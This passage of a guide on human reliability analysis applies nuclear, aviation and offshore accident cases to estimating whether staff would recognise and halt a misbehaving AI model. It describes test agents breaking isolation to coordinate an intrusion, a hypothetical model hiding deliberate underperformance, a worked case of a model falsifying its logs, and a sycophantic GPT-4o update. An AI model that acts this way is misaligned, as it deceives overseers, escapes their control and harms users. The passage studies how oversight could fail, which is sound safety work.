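A more basic limitation of the lognormal calculation is that it assumes everyone eventually gets the right answer. With enough time, the probability of failure falls towards zero, as it does on THERP's curve. But a team that has settled on the wrong answer may have stopped working on the problem, so more time may not help.

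### How operators misread the reactor at Three Mile Island

The best-known example is the decision at Three Mile Island to cut back the water that the core needed. Early on March 28, 1979, the main feedwater stopped and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open on the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure. A light on the control panel went out when the electrical command holding the valve open ended, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut.

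Coolant kept escaping through the valve, and the pressure fell until water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the water level there rose while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor. They had been trained to judge the amount of coolant by the level in the pressurizer and never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they concluded that the system held too much water.

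Some of the evidence contradicted them. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, as it would be if the valve were open. But the operators knew that valves there had been leaking before the accident, so a high temperature looked normal. Falling pressure should also have suggested a leak, but it was hard to reconcile with a rising water level.

The leak continued for about 2 hours and 20 minutes, until a newly arrived supervisor suggested closing a backup valve. By then the core was short of water, and about half of the core eventually melted. THERP's curve, published four years later, gives a chance of about 5 in 100,000 that a crew would still not have diagnosed the problem correctly after that long.

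Each of the operators' inferences was reasonable by itself. More time with the same instruments and the same beliefs might not have helped them much. The newly arrived supervisor had spent less time on the problem but was less committed to their explanation.

### How ATHEANA looks for misleading contexts

Analysts can use ATHEANA to search for situations like this before they happen. The NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) uses Three Mile Island as an example. The method assumes that highly trained people with detailed procedures seldom fail at random. According to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Kelly and Boring's 2009 course for the NRC, such people tend to fail when their training and procedures don't fit the situation or when the circumstances are unusual in some other way.

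The analyst works with a team that includes operators and trainers. They first describe how the accident would normally unfold and what the operators would expect to see. The team then looks for weaknesses in those expectations, as Dawson (2007) explains in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events*. People may expect an event to resemble one they saw recently or practised often. They may also follow informal rules, such as stepping in before an automatic system does.

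Next, the team looks for plausible departures from the normal accident that would expose those weaknesses. Dawson notes that no serious nuclear accident on record developed from the standard scenario, so there is good reason to spend most of the effort on this step. Kelly and Boring list situations to look for, including missing information, misleading information, other activity that hides the underlying problem, and "garden path" problems, in which strong evidence points to the wrong answer. Three Mile Island had at least two of these, because the light was misleading and the pressurizer level strongly supported the wrong conclusion.

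The team also asks whether people would correct themselves in time. A new cue has to be strong enough to overcome the original diagnosis, and staff who are busy with something else may miss it. Once the team has described the contexts, experts estimate the probabilities. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{wrong reading persists}) = \sum_i P(\text{context}_i) \times P(\text{wrong reading} \mid \text{context}_i) \times P(\text{no correction in time} \mid \text{both})$$

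The main objection is that the result depends heavily on the analyst. Kim and colleagues note that ATHEANA demands great expertise and offers neither a fixed list of performance shaping factors nor explicit guidelines. Two teams could imagine different contexts and arrive at very different numbers. The search is still useful even if nobody trusts the final probability, because it identifies the explanation that staff would find most natural.

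### How misbehaviour by an AI system can look ordinary

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face suggests that engineers could make similar mistakes about an AI system. The innocent explanations below are inferences from the circumstances, not accounts by the people involved.

*The Law of Stop* reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board of their own, and 700 of them joined the attack.

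Hugging Face could see only the intruder, so an ordinary criminal attack was the natural explanation, and the company could block the intrusion without knowing the true one. OpenAI needed to know more, because only it could stop the agents at their source. It was running the test and was better placed to find the messages. But staff expect to see hacking in a test of hacking, so they could easily have mistaken signs of a real attack for part of the exercise. An engineer who believes that every target is simulated would take a record of a successful break-in as a good test score, and would have to question the test setup to see it as evidence of a crime.

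OpenAI took four days to trace the agents. If recognition times followed the lognormal distribution in the worked case, a delay at least that long would occur about 2 percent of the time with an error factor of 3, and about 8 percent with an error factor of 5. This suggests the wider spread or a longer median, but the evidence is weak because the incident involved two companies and became famous partly because it went badly.

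Even after OpenAI found the source, the first explanation was incomplete. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, and early accounts described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Reports published on August 26 instead described hundreds of agents acting together. A developer relying on the first account might have suspended one agent and left the others running.

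Misbehaviour could also look like ordinary poor work. In a hypothetical example, a model holds back on one kind of task and gives no sign of it. It completes 10 percent of those tasks, but 15 percent of equally hard tasks of another kind.

To a user, this would look like a difficult project. Someone who compared 20 items of each kind would expect two successes on the first kind and three on the second, a difference nobody would find suspicious. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need nearly 700 items of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. A customer who used the model for only one kind of work would have nothing to compare.

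### Adding a wrong reading to the worked case

The lead in the worked case doesn't need a full diagnosis to order a halt, because the threshold for halting is only about 1 percent. If the safety team is 95 percent sure it has found a logging bug, there is still a 5 percent chance of something worse, which is enough to justify suspension.

This makes the developer's task easier than that of the operators at Three Mile Island, who had to work out which of two opposite actions was right. But the advantage disappears if the safety team reports only its most likely explanation. A team that is 95 percent sure the cause is a logging bug might honestly report "It's a logging bug", and the lead would never hear about the other 5 percent. Recognition therefore fails if the team wrongly rules out falsification or leaves it out of its report to the lead.

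An ATHEANA team would look for circumstances that make such a report likely. The most obvious is a known logging bug in the same product, which would give engineers a ready explanation for the omissions even though it didn't cause them. At Three Mile Island, operators similarly attributed a high pipe temperature to a known leak when it should have alarmed them.

Every probability in this example is invented. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that such a bug is already on file when the customer's report arrives. In that context, half of all teams blame the bug, and 80 percent of those don't correct themselves in time. If no such bug is on file, only 5 percent of teams dismiss the report, and half of those fail to correct themselves. The chance that a wrong reading persists is

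$$(0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8) + (0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.5) = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10$$

The other 90 percent of teams can still be too slow, so the chance that recognition fails is

$$P(\text{recognition fails}) = 0.10 + 0.90 \times P(\text{too slow})$$

The result depends on how many hours the analyst allows and which error factor seems right:

| Hours allowed for recognition | Error factor | Too slow | Wrong or too slow |
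|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | 5% | 15% |
| 72 | 5 | 13% | 22% |
| 50 | 3 | 14% | 22% |
| 50 | 5 | 23% | 30% |

The rows that allow 50 hours are more realistic because they leave time to decide and act. They still depend on those later stages going to plan, and the lead may hesitate even after hearing that falsification is possible.

A known bug is on file in only a fifth of incidents, but those incidents account for four fifths of the persistent wrong readings. If the developer had no such bugs, the chance of a persistent wrong reading would fall from 10 to 2.5 percent, and the total in the last row would fall from 30 to about 25 percent. Most of that 25 percent would come from slow recognition.

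## Estimate whether people who see the danger will stop the system

Suppose the safety team in the worked case tells the incident lead in good time that the model may be falsifying its logs. The lead now knows about the danger, so THERP's diagnosis curve is of no further use, but the lead still has to order the suspension. People sometimes understand a danger and know what they are supposed to do, but put it off until it is too late.

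A lognormal calculation of response times can account for some of this, because a slow decision lengthens the total. But it treats the delay as slowness, and a lead who hopes to avoid the suspension altogether may keep delaying until the available time runs out.

HRA mostly assumes that operators will be willing to act, except for a few emergency actions that protect the reactor core at great expense to the plant. These actions are probably the closest nuclear equivalent to suspending a commercial AI model.

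### Reactor crews and pilots who held off

The clearest nuclear case happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on June 9, 1985. The main feedwater stopped and the reactor tripped at about 1:35 a.m. Around six minutes later the plant lost its auxiliary feedwater, and the steam generators began to boil dry. The emergency procedure called for feed and bleed once the steam generators were dry. The shift supervisor knew this but held off because he expected the auxiliary pumps to be back soon. Operators restarted the pumps by hand, and water reached the steam generators again about 12 minutes after it had stopped.

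This is hard to score. The supervisor departed from the procedure, but the core was not damaged, so the human failure event did not occur. The core avoided damage because the repair worked in time, and nobody could have been sure it would when the supervisor decided to wait.

Other well-known delays are harder to interpret. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on March 22, 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to a cable seal at about 12:20 p.m. The control room heard about the fire some 15 minutes later, and instruments began to behave oddly at about 12:40. Operators shut down Unit 1 by hand at 12:51 and Unit 2 at 1:00. We can't tell from these times alone whether they waited because they were reluctant to stop generating electricity.

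The longer delay at Browns Ferry was in using water on the fire. The chief of the local fire department recommended it during the afternoon, but the plant superintendent did not agree until the evening. Staff then put the fire out in about 20 minutes, more than seven hours after it had started. The superintendent had the authority to refuse the right action even after someone with the relevant expertise had recommended it.

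The failures at Salem 1 in New Jersey in February 1983 involved much less waiting. Just after midnight on February 25, the automatic system ordered a trip, but the circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stayed closed. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. They had to notice the problem, understand it and act in that time, so the delay is poor evidence of reluctance. The same breakers had failed three days earlier, but an operator had tripped the reactor manually at almost the same moment, and nobody recognised that the automatic trip had not worked.

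On April 7, 1994, river grass clogged the intake for the water that cools the condenser at Salem 1. The crew cut power quickly but did not trip the reactor. The coolant became too cold, an operator withdrew control rods to warm it, and power climbed from about 7 percent to 25 percent, where an automatic trip shut the reactor down. An earlier manual trip would have prevented the climb. The sequence of events doesn't show whether anyone considered one and decided against it.

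Four incidents can show that such delays happen, but not how often. Aviation has a far larger sample. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, if the aircraft is still too fast, too high or badly aligned when it descends to a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots go around in only about 3 percent of these unstable approaches and land in the rest.

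An analyst shouldn't copy 97 percent into a risk model as an HEP. An HEP assumes that the action was needed, but most unstable approaches end in a safe landing because the rule includes a generous margin. Pilots may also go around more often when the danger is obvious. Still, pilots are trained professionals with a written rule, a rehearsed manoeuvre and their own lives at stake, so the figure makes it hard to assume that people will carry out a disruptive action just because a procedure requires it.

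### Feed and bleed with and without a decision

Some HRA estimates do make that assumption. *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, by Hunter, Pan and colleagues, uses IDHEAS-ECA to estimate how often operators would fail to start feed and bleed. In its main scenario, a plant loses outside power, the reactor trips, the main feedwater pumps have no power and the auxiliary pumps fail. When the water in the steam generators falls below a stated level, the procedure requires the crew to start feed and bleed immediately.

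They assessed each of the method's five stages in turn:

| Stage | Probability of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.003 | Alarms from the power loss compete with those from the failed pumps |
| Understanding | 0.001 | Instruments are clear and crews train for the event |
| Decision | Left out | The procedure dictates the action |
| Execution | 0.0001 | The crew operates a few switches in the control room |
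| Coordination | Left out | One crew does everything |

The competing alarms matter a good deal, since they raise the detection figure from a base value of 0.0001. The chance that at least one stage fails is one minus the chance that all of them succeed:

$$P_c = 1 - (0.997 \times 0.999 \times 0.9999) \approx 0.004$$

This cognitive part of the HEP assumes that the crew has enough time. The method adds a second part for the chance that the crew runs out of time. Hunter and colleagues assumed that crews would typically need 5 minutes after the cue and would have at least 20. With a fairly narrow spread of response times, the chance of being too slow was 0.0005, so the total stayed at about 0.004.

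Omitting the decision stage makes a large difference. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that a crew might hesitate while trying to restore the auxiliary pumps, and say that the cognitive part could then rise to 0.02. They don't show how they reached that figure. The calculation they refer to is for a harder scenario and gives 0.04.

In the harder scenario, the main feedwater pumps are unavailable, but the crew might still get water into the steam generators with the condensate pumps, which normally supply the main pumps. The crew therefore has a reason to wait. Hunter and colleagues included the decision stage and adjusted it for emotional stress and for goals that are hard to rank. If the whole increase in failure probability comes from the decision stage, that stage has a failure probability of about 0.036, roughly nine times that of all the other stages together.

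They also widened the spread of response times in this scenario, because crews might be slow while they tried to recover the other water supply. That risks counting the same hesitation twice, once as a failed decision and once as a slow response. The double counting would hardly affect this result, because the time part adds only 0.004. But an analyst of an AI halt who had already allowed for a long and uncertain decision time would risk the same double counting by adding a separate probability of reluctance.

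The NRC's standard risk models use an average probability of 0.02 that a crew will fail to start feed and bleed, in nearly every scenario at every pressurized-water reactor. That average is five times the IDHEAS-ECA estimate for one of these scenarios and half the estimate for the other. The two scenarios differ mainly in whether the crew can see an alternative to feed and bleed.

### How IDHEAS models a deliberate delay

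The version of IDHEAS for reactors running at power has a failure mode called "delay implementation". As Xing and colleagues define it, the crew understands the situation and knows what action it must take, but puts the action off for so long that it fails. The crew may hope to avoid an expensive action, or it may think it has more time than it does.

The analyst answers up to three questions. The first is whether the crew is reluctant to act. The analyst counts the crew as reluctant only if operators can decide how quickly to follow procedures, the action has a downside such as a long shutdown, and the crew believes a workable alternative is about to succeed. Otherwise, the analyst treats the crew as willing.

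Next, the analyst asks whether the crew would misjudge how much time it has to act. This is likely if there is much less time than usual, or if the event doesn't resemble the ones in training and the training never explained how much time the procedure allows. Finally, the analyst asks whether anything would prompt the crew again, such as a second alarm at a lower water level or a colleague assigned to watch for the limit.

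The answers lead to one of seven average probabilities:

| Reluctance and an alternative | Judgement of the margin | Further cue | Probability of waiting too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Wrong | No | 0.17 |
| Present | Wrong | Yes | 0.011 |
| Present | Right | No | 0.038 |
| Present | Right | Yes | 0.0065 |
| Absent | Wrong | No | 0.0034 |
| Absent | Wrong | Yes | 0.00022 |
| Absent | Right | Either | 0.000017 |

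Without a further cue, reluctance makes a crew that misjudges its margin 50 times more likely to fail, and a crew that judges it correctly more than 2,000 times more likely to fail.

Xing and colleagues apply the method to feed and bleed after a total loss of feedwater. They judge that the crew would not be reluctant, since crews train not to delay. Delay then contributes 0.000017 to a total of about 0.00056. If the analyst instead judged that the crew was reluctant but understood its margin, and that no further cue would come, the total would be about 0.039, nearly 70 times higher, and almost all of it would come from delay.

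An analyst can give that answer on little evidence, because the method's guidance allows them to assume there is no reluctance if the plant's philosophy is to carry out required actions without delay. Davis-Besse's procedure called for feed and bleed, but its supervisor waited. A stricter culture of compliance since then may well have made such delays rarer, but the analyst should look for evidence from simulators or past events before accepting a 2,000-fold reduction.

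The probabilities are expert judgements. A panel that included operator trainers and HRA analysts produced them in workshops, with some data on human error to guide them. The panel ran short of time and agreed on only some of the method's probabilities, so the project filled gaps by interpolation. Some experts also found it hard to separate how likely a set of conditions was from how often a crew would fail in them, and they tended to give lower failure estimates when the conditions seemed unlikely.

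The values for a further cue also look doubtful. Xing and colleagues warn that an alarm may help less when a crew is reluctant, because reluctance could keep the crew from responding. That seems right, since a second reminder adds little for someone who has already decided to ignore the first. Yet in the table, a further cue cuts the probability of error by a factor of about 15 for crews that misjudge their margin, whether or not they are reluctant. The figure of 0.011 for a reluctant crew with a further cue is therefore probably too low.

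### Deliberate violations and half measures

US nuclear companies often use another approach, the cause-based decision tree method, developed by the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body. NRC guidance on analysing fires at nuclear plants reproduces its eight trees, one of which covers deliberate violations of a procedure. It has four questions:

- Does the crew believe the instructions suit the situation?
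- Would following them to the letter have bad consequences, such as damage to the plant or a release of radioactivity?
- Is there a fairly obvious alternative that seems to achieve some of the same goals without those consequences? Waiting can count as one.
- Does the company have a policy of following procedures to the letter, and does it enforce it?

The crew's belief in the instructions may depend mainly on whether they have tried them in a simulator and found that they worked. The policy question is stricter than its counterpart in IDHEAS because it also covers enforcement.

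Of the tree's five possible results, three are negligible, one is 0.5 and one is 1.0. An analyst who uses it must therefore conclude that a violation either almost never happens or happens at least half the time. This is crude, but it fits the idea that a crew with a strong reason to disobey is no longer making a random error. The tree's main weakness is that a small disagreement about one answer can move the result from nearly zero to 0.5 or more.

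Under the guidance, a delay also may not count as a violation if the response eventually succeeds, so the supervisor at Davis-Besse might not have committed one, since feedwater returned. That seems reasonable for scoring outcomes, but it is a bad way to learn how willing people are to act. A company that reviewed only its failures would not learn how often its staff had delayed and avoided harm by luck.

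A reluctant person can also do something milder. IDHEAS has a separate failure mode for this, choosing an inappropriate strategy when the procedure offers more than one. Analysts ask whether the crew prefers the right strategy, whether the crew sees clear advantages in it, and whether the crew could notice its mistake and change course. If all the answers are unfavourable, the average probability of failure is 0.52, but a chance to change course lowers it to 0.082. Xing and colleagues expect analysts to need this mode mainly for severe accidents and other situations in which operators must use more judgement.

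Discretion also seems to affect how much crews differ in speed. The same fire guidance gives typical spreads for three kinds of action: those that a crew takes as soon as it sees a cue, those that it must start when a measurement reaches a stated limit, and those that it must diagnose and complete before a limit. Crews vary least when they must start at the limit. For pressurized-water reactors, the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time is 0.38 for these actions, compared with 0.77 for actions that crews must finish before a limit. A slow crew at the 95th percentile therefore takes about 1.9 times as long as a typical crew when it must start at the limit, and about 3.5 times as long when it must finish before the limit.

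The 0.77 is a deliberately cautious estimate based on a single data point, and the tasks differ in other ways. But the order is the same for boiling-water reactors, though the difference is smaller (0.58 against 0.75). These results modestly support the idea that people act more predictably when somebody has decided in advance what should trigger the action.

### Will the incident lead order the suspension?

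The following details of the worked case are also invented. The developer's procedure for suspected misconduct allows the incident lead to suspend the model but leaves the timing to the lead's judgement. By hour 26, the safety team has reported a 95 percent chance of a logging bug and a 5 percent chance of falsification, which is well above the 1 percent threshold for halting. A short wait could still be sensible, so the probability to estimate is that the lead waits too long.

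The HEP applies only to the cases in which the model really is falsifying its logs. In those cases, if the safety team runs one more test before the suspension, a reassuring result will either never come or be wrong. The test is still tempting because the team thinks a bug is 19 times more likely, so the lead would be right to expect that the test will probably confirm the bug and make the suspension unnecessary. Each inconclusive test can also justify another. Even a clean result may not mean much if the model is deceptive, whereas the crew at Davis-Besse could at least see whether water was flowing again.

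At hour 26, the clock shows 46 hours remaining, but the lead has only 34 to 40 in which to decide, because the order has to go out by hour 66 or, to be safe, by hour 60. If recognition takes 50 hours, the clock shows 22 and the lead has 10 to 16. A lead who has rehearsed only outages, in which customers complain until somebody acts, may have no sense of a deadline that passes without any prompt.

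A needless suspension would cost the company 10 million dollars, and everyone would know who had ordered it. Both nuclear methods include questions about the downside of an action, but neither includes one specifically about how much of it falls on the person who gives the order. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a single lead may have to defend the decision to customers and executives while the evidence still favours an innocent explanation.

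The threshold formula can show the effect. Suppose the lead feels that missing a real danger would be four times as bad, personally, as ordering a needless suspension. The lead's private threshold is then

$$\frac{C}{C+L} = \frac{1}{1+4} = 20\%$$

At a 5 percent chance of falsification, halting is in the public's interest but waiting is in the lead's. The lead may wait without being selfish or even aware of this conflict, simply because the blame for a needless halt is easier to imagine than the damage from failing to halt. Pressure from the rest of the organisation could further raise the lead's private threshold for halting.

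In the IDHEAS tree, reluctance is present because the lead has discretion, the action has serious drawbacks and the alternative is attractive. The rehearsals did not cover this kind of event or its deadline, so the analyst should assume the lead will misjudge the margin. The procedure does not prompt the lead again as hour 60 approaches. These answers give a probability of 0.17 that the lead waits too long.

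Other answers are defensible. If the lead has worked out the latest safe hour for an order, the probability falls to 0.038. An automatic reminder at hour 60 would lower the original 0.17 to 0.011 according to the table, though it may be less effective if the lead is still hoping for a reassuring test.

If the procedure required suspension as soon as the chance of misconduct exceeded 1 percent, an analyst could also cite that rule. The lead would no longer have discretion, so the analyst would treat reluctance as absent, and the probability would fall from 0.17 to 0.0034. Airlines' experience with unstable approaches is a strong reason not to accept that reduction based on the rule alone. The reduction would be more convincing if the developer could show that its staff had suspended models on such thin evidence before.

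The violation tree is harder to apply, because a lead with discretion over timing doesn't violate anything by waiting. The tree would apply under the stricter procedure. The staff have never tried suspending a model that appears to work normally, compliance is expensive, waiting looks reasonable, and the developer has no record of enforcing the rule. All four answers are unfavourable, so a negligible probability of violation would be hard to defend.

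The lead might also compromise by removing permission to delete files but leaving the model running. If the procedure allows restriction, the lead may well prefer it because it is less disruptive and easier to reverse. The model would keep its other credentials, so this would count as a failure under the event's definition. The corresponding IDHEAS values are 0.52 if nobody revisits the choice and 0.082 if somebody checks whether the restriction has worked and can still order a full suspension. An analyst shouldn't simply add either value to the 0.17, because delay and compromise are two outcomes of the same reluctance.

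All of these figures come from methods for control-room crews, who usually have minutes to act. A lead with two days has more time to be persuaded by colleagues but also to find reasons for waiting, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. For the invented case, 0.17 is a reasonable working estimate of the chance that a lead who knows about the danger fails to order a full suspension in time. A fair range is from about 0.04, for a lead who understands the deadline, to about 0.5, for one who has an easy half measure available and nobody to question it.

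## Account for commercial and schedule pressure

The working estimate of 0.17 is for an incident lead who decides alone. In practice, the lead would have managers, customers and perhaps a launch date to think about. Pressure from them could raise the probability of failure by leaving staff less time to check for problems, increasing the evidence people demand before they will stop, and moving the decision to somebody who would be worse off if the work stopped.

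Less checking makes late recognition more likely, a demand for more evidence raises the threshold for halting, and a change of decision maker changes whose losses count in setting that threshold. Most accidents involve some mixture of the three, but one dominates in each of the cases below.

### Postponing an inspection at Davis-Besse

In 2001, sixteen years after its supervisor held off feed and bleed, the Davis-Besse plant had another reason to stop. Early that year, inspectors at a different US plant found dangerous cracks in nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A badly cracked nozzle could break off and let coolant escape. In August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31.

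Davis-Besse had to shut down for the inspection, and its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to force an earlier shutdown, but the two sides eventually settled on February 16, which was 47 days after the NRC's date and 42 days before the company's. The way cracks grow gives no reason to prefer a date near the middle.

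The inspection found leaking nozzles. Beside one of them, boric acid from the coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only the vessel's stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, to hold the coolant in. Earlier checks could have caught this. During the refuelling stop in 2000, workers cleaned the lid but left deposits that hid part of its surface. For about a decade, managers had also postponed cutting openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

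The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had largely driven the delay. The NRC's chairman rejected the report as unfair, and the staff had a risk calculation that supported waiting. But the staff relied partly on the company's descriptions of past inspections, and FirstEnergy later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had misled the NRC. Even if the staff judged the evidence fairly, they had less of it because checks had been postponed for years.

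### Reversing the burden of proof before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch would be unusually cold. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would stiffen and seal too slowly. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and hot gas had leaked past some of them. That evening Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees.

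NASA managers disputed the reasoning. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. One of the engineers recalls, in an account on the Online Ethics Center website, that Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked quietly whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol reversed its advice, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

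Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues were instead trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they could never have proved it, since five of the joints did not fail. A joint with a one in ten chance of failing will pass most tests, even though it is far too dangerous to fly.

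Lack of time explains little of this, because the engineers first met about 19 hours before the scheduled launch. The required standard of evidence mattered more. In the worked case, the safety team reports a 5 percent chance of falsification, which is odds of 19 to 1 against. If executives asked the lead to show that falsification was more likely than not, the team would need new evidence more than 19 times as likely under falsification as under a logging bug. If they wanted 95 percent certainty, the evidence would have to be 361 times as likely. When the model writes its own logs, evidence that strong may not turn up before the backups expire.

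The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), also doubted that managers had knowingly traded safety for the schedule, and argued that they had gradually come to regard damage to the seals as normal. The commission's own report supports her view, since it found that NASA's booster manager had waived a launch constraint on the joints for six flights in a row. If Vaughan is right, an analyst who asks staff whether they feel pressure to carry on could get a sincere "no" from people whose standards have already slipped.

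### Waiting for permission while Piper Alpha burned

Gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, at about 10 p.m. on July 6, 1988. Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, pumped oil into the same export pipeline. A shutdown valve on the burning platform apparently failed to close tightly, so the neighbours' oil flowed backwards and fed the fire (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018). The burning oil heated the gas pipelines until they burst.

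The first gas pipeline burst at about 10:20. Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00. If an analyst defines the human failure event as failing to stop the oil before the first pipeline burst, the crews had about 20 minutes and neither acted in time. Macleod and Richardson think shutting the oil lines would probably have made a difference, although nobody could have emptied the gas pipelines fast enough to matter. The disaster killed 167 people, and there is no way to tell how many an earlier shutdown would have saved.

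The crews could see the fire, but according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, they did not feel empowered to stop production without instructions from shore. Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay to the loss of communications after the first explosion. Both explanations could be right, because a crew that waits for permission needs someone who can tell it what is happening. In effect, the decision had moved to managers who were responsible for production and could not see the fire. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a similar danger in badly designed oversight of AI, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

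Commercial pressure also affected Piper Alpha before the fire. At a National Academies workshop, Steve Rae, a survivor of the disaster, said the platform would normally have shut down for three to six weeks in summer to test its safety valves. In 1988, oil demand and cash flow were too high for the operator to consider a shutdown, so staff did the work while production continued. The explosion probably began with a leak where workers had removed one of those valves.

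### How HRA represents an organisation

SPAR-H accounts for most commercial and schedule pressure through a single performance shaping factor called "work processes", which covers safety culture, planning, communication and management support. The analyst rates it poor, nominal or good, and a poor rating doubles the base error rate for diagnosis. The factor is quick to rate, but a poor rating could reflect either a careless shift handover or a chief executive who punishes delays.

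The work process analysis model, which Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis published in 1994, is more detailed. An analyst chooses a routine process, such as repairing faulty equipment, and breaks it into steps: ranking, planning, scheduling and doing the job, then testing the equipment and returning it to service. At each step the analyst looks for checks that should catch a mistake and for organisational weaknesses that could defeat those checks. Ratings of the plant's organisation then modify the probabilities in the risk model, and one weakness, such as poor communication, can raise several of them at once.

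An analyst could break the suspension of an AI model into steps in the same way, starting with the support desk's ranking of the customer's report. If managers reward the desk for closing reports quickly, pressure affects this first step, long before anyone considers the cost of a halt.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell started from an accident and worked backwards. *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* links the events of the fire to particular decisions and then to the structure, procedures and culture that produced them. *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms* builds this chain into a probabilistic model, so that an analyst can consider a change in maintenance procedures alongside the addition of backup equipment. Murphy and Paté-Cornell later developed the idea into a general framework linking management, people's actions and the physical system. Applied to a halt, it amounts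 to

$$P(\text{no halt} \mid \text{organisation}) = \sum_i P(\text{condition}_i \mid \text{organisation}) \times P(\text{no halt} \mid \text{condition}_i)$$

The conditions might be "the lead has full authority" and "an executive must approve". The organisation affects the result only by making some conditions more common, so the analyst has to explain how commercial and schedule pressure does this.

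More recent models simulate the work itself. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches*, modelled 40 years of wear and maintenance on a brass coupling in two emergency generators. They used IDHEAS-ECA to estimate how often staff would miss damage, make the wrong decision about it or repair it badly. The chance of a bad repair contributed more to the uncertainty in their result than the physics of the metal did. But they had no direct data to validate the simulation, and a boardroom's decisions would be much harder to model than the maintenance of a coupling.

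### Why the effects are hard to measure

Each plant has only one management, so a study of ten plants has roughly ten independent observations of management, even if each plant has recorded thousands of errors. Investigators look hard for organisational faults after an accident but seldom examine decisions that turned out well under the same pressure. Simulators also provide little evidence about commercial pressure, because shutting down a simulated reactor costs nobody any money.

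Performance shaping factors also tend to occur together. A company in a hurry may have tired staff, sparse procedures and poor communication, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* groups correlated factors statistically and identifies combinations that raise the chance of error by more than the sum of their separate effects. Treating factors as independent can therefore make an estimate too low or too high.

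The estimate is too high when the analyst counts the same pressure twice. In the worked case, the IDHEAS estimate of 0.17 already reflects the lead's reluctance to order an expensive suspension. If the analyst then applied two SPAR-H multipliers, doubling the estimate for high stress and again for poor work processes, it would rise to 0.68. Yet the only evidence for either adjustment might be that a suspension costs 10 million dollars. To justify another adjustment, the analyst should be able to point to a separate effect, such as exhaustion that leads to mistakes, rather than the fear of the sales department felt by a lead who understands the evidence.

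### What AI developers have done under pressure

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

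As at Thiokol, experienced people had a concern they could not quantify, and favourable numbers outweighed it. The comparison is limited because Thiokol's engineers had identified the danger and OpenAI's testers had not. OpenAI also mentions no deadline or competitor. The only commercial influence it documents is the weight it gave to users' approval.

Withdrawing the update went much better. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday staff had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. They changed its instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a large user base did not prevent a quick reversal. However, an earlier version was ready to restore, and many users were complaining publicly, whereas the lead in the worked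 case has one puzzling report from one customer.

After an embarrassing release, OpenAI promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good. This rightly lowers the standard of evidence for stopping, but a promise made then is weak evidence of what staff would do shortly before an important release.

Customers can also push a developer to undo a withdrawal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI had removed the model to simplify its product, not for safety reasons. But a developer that suspended a popular model for safety reasons could face similar protests, possibly before staff had finished checking a repair.

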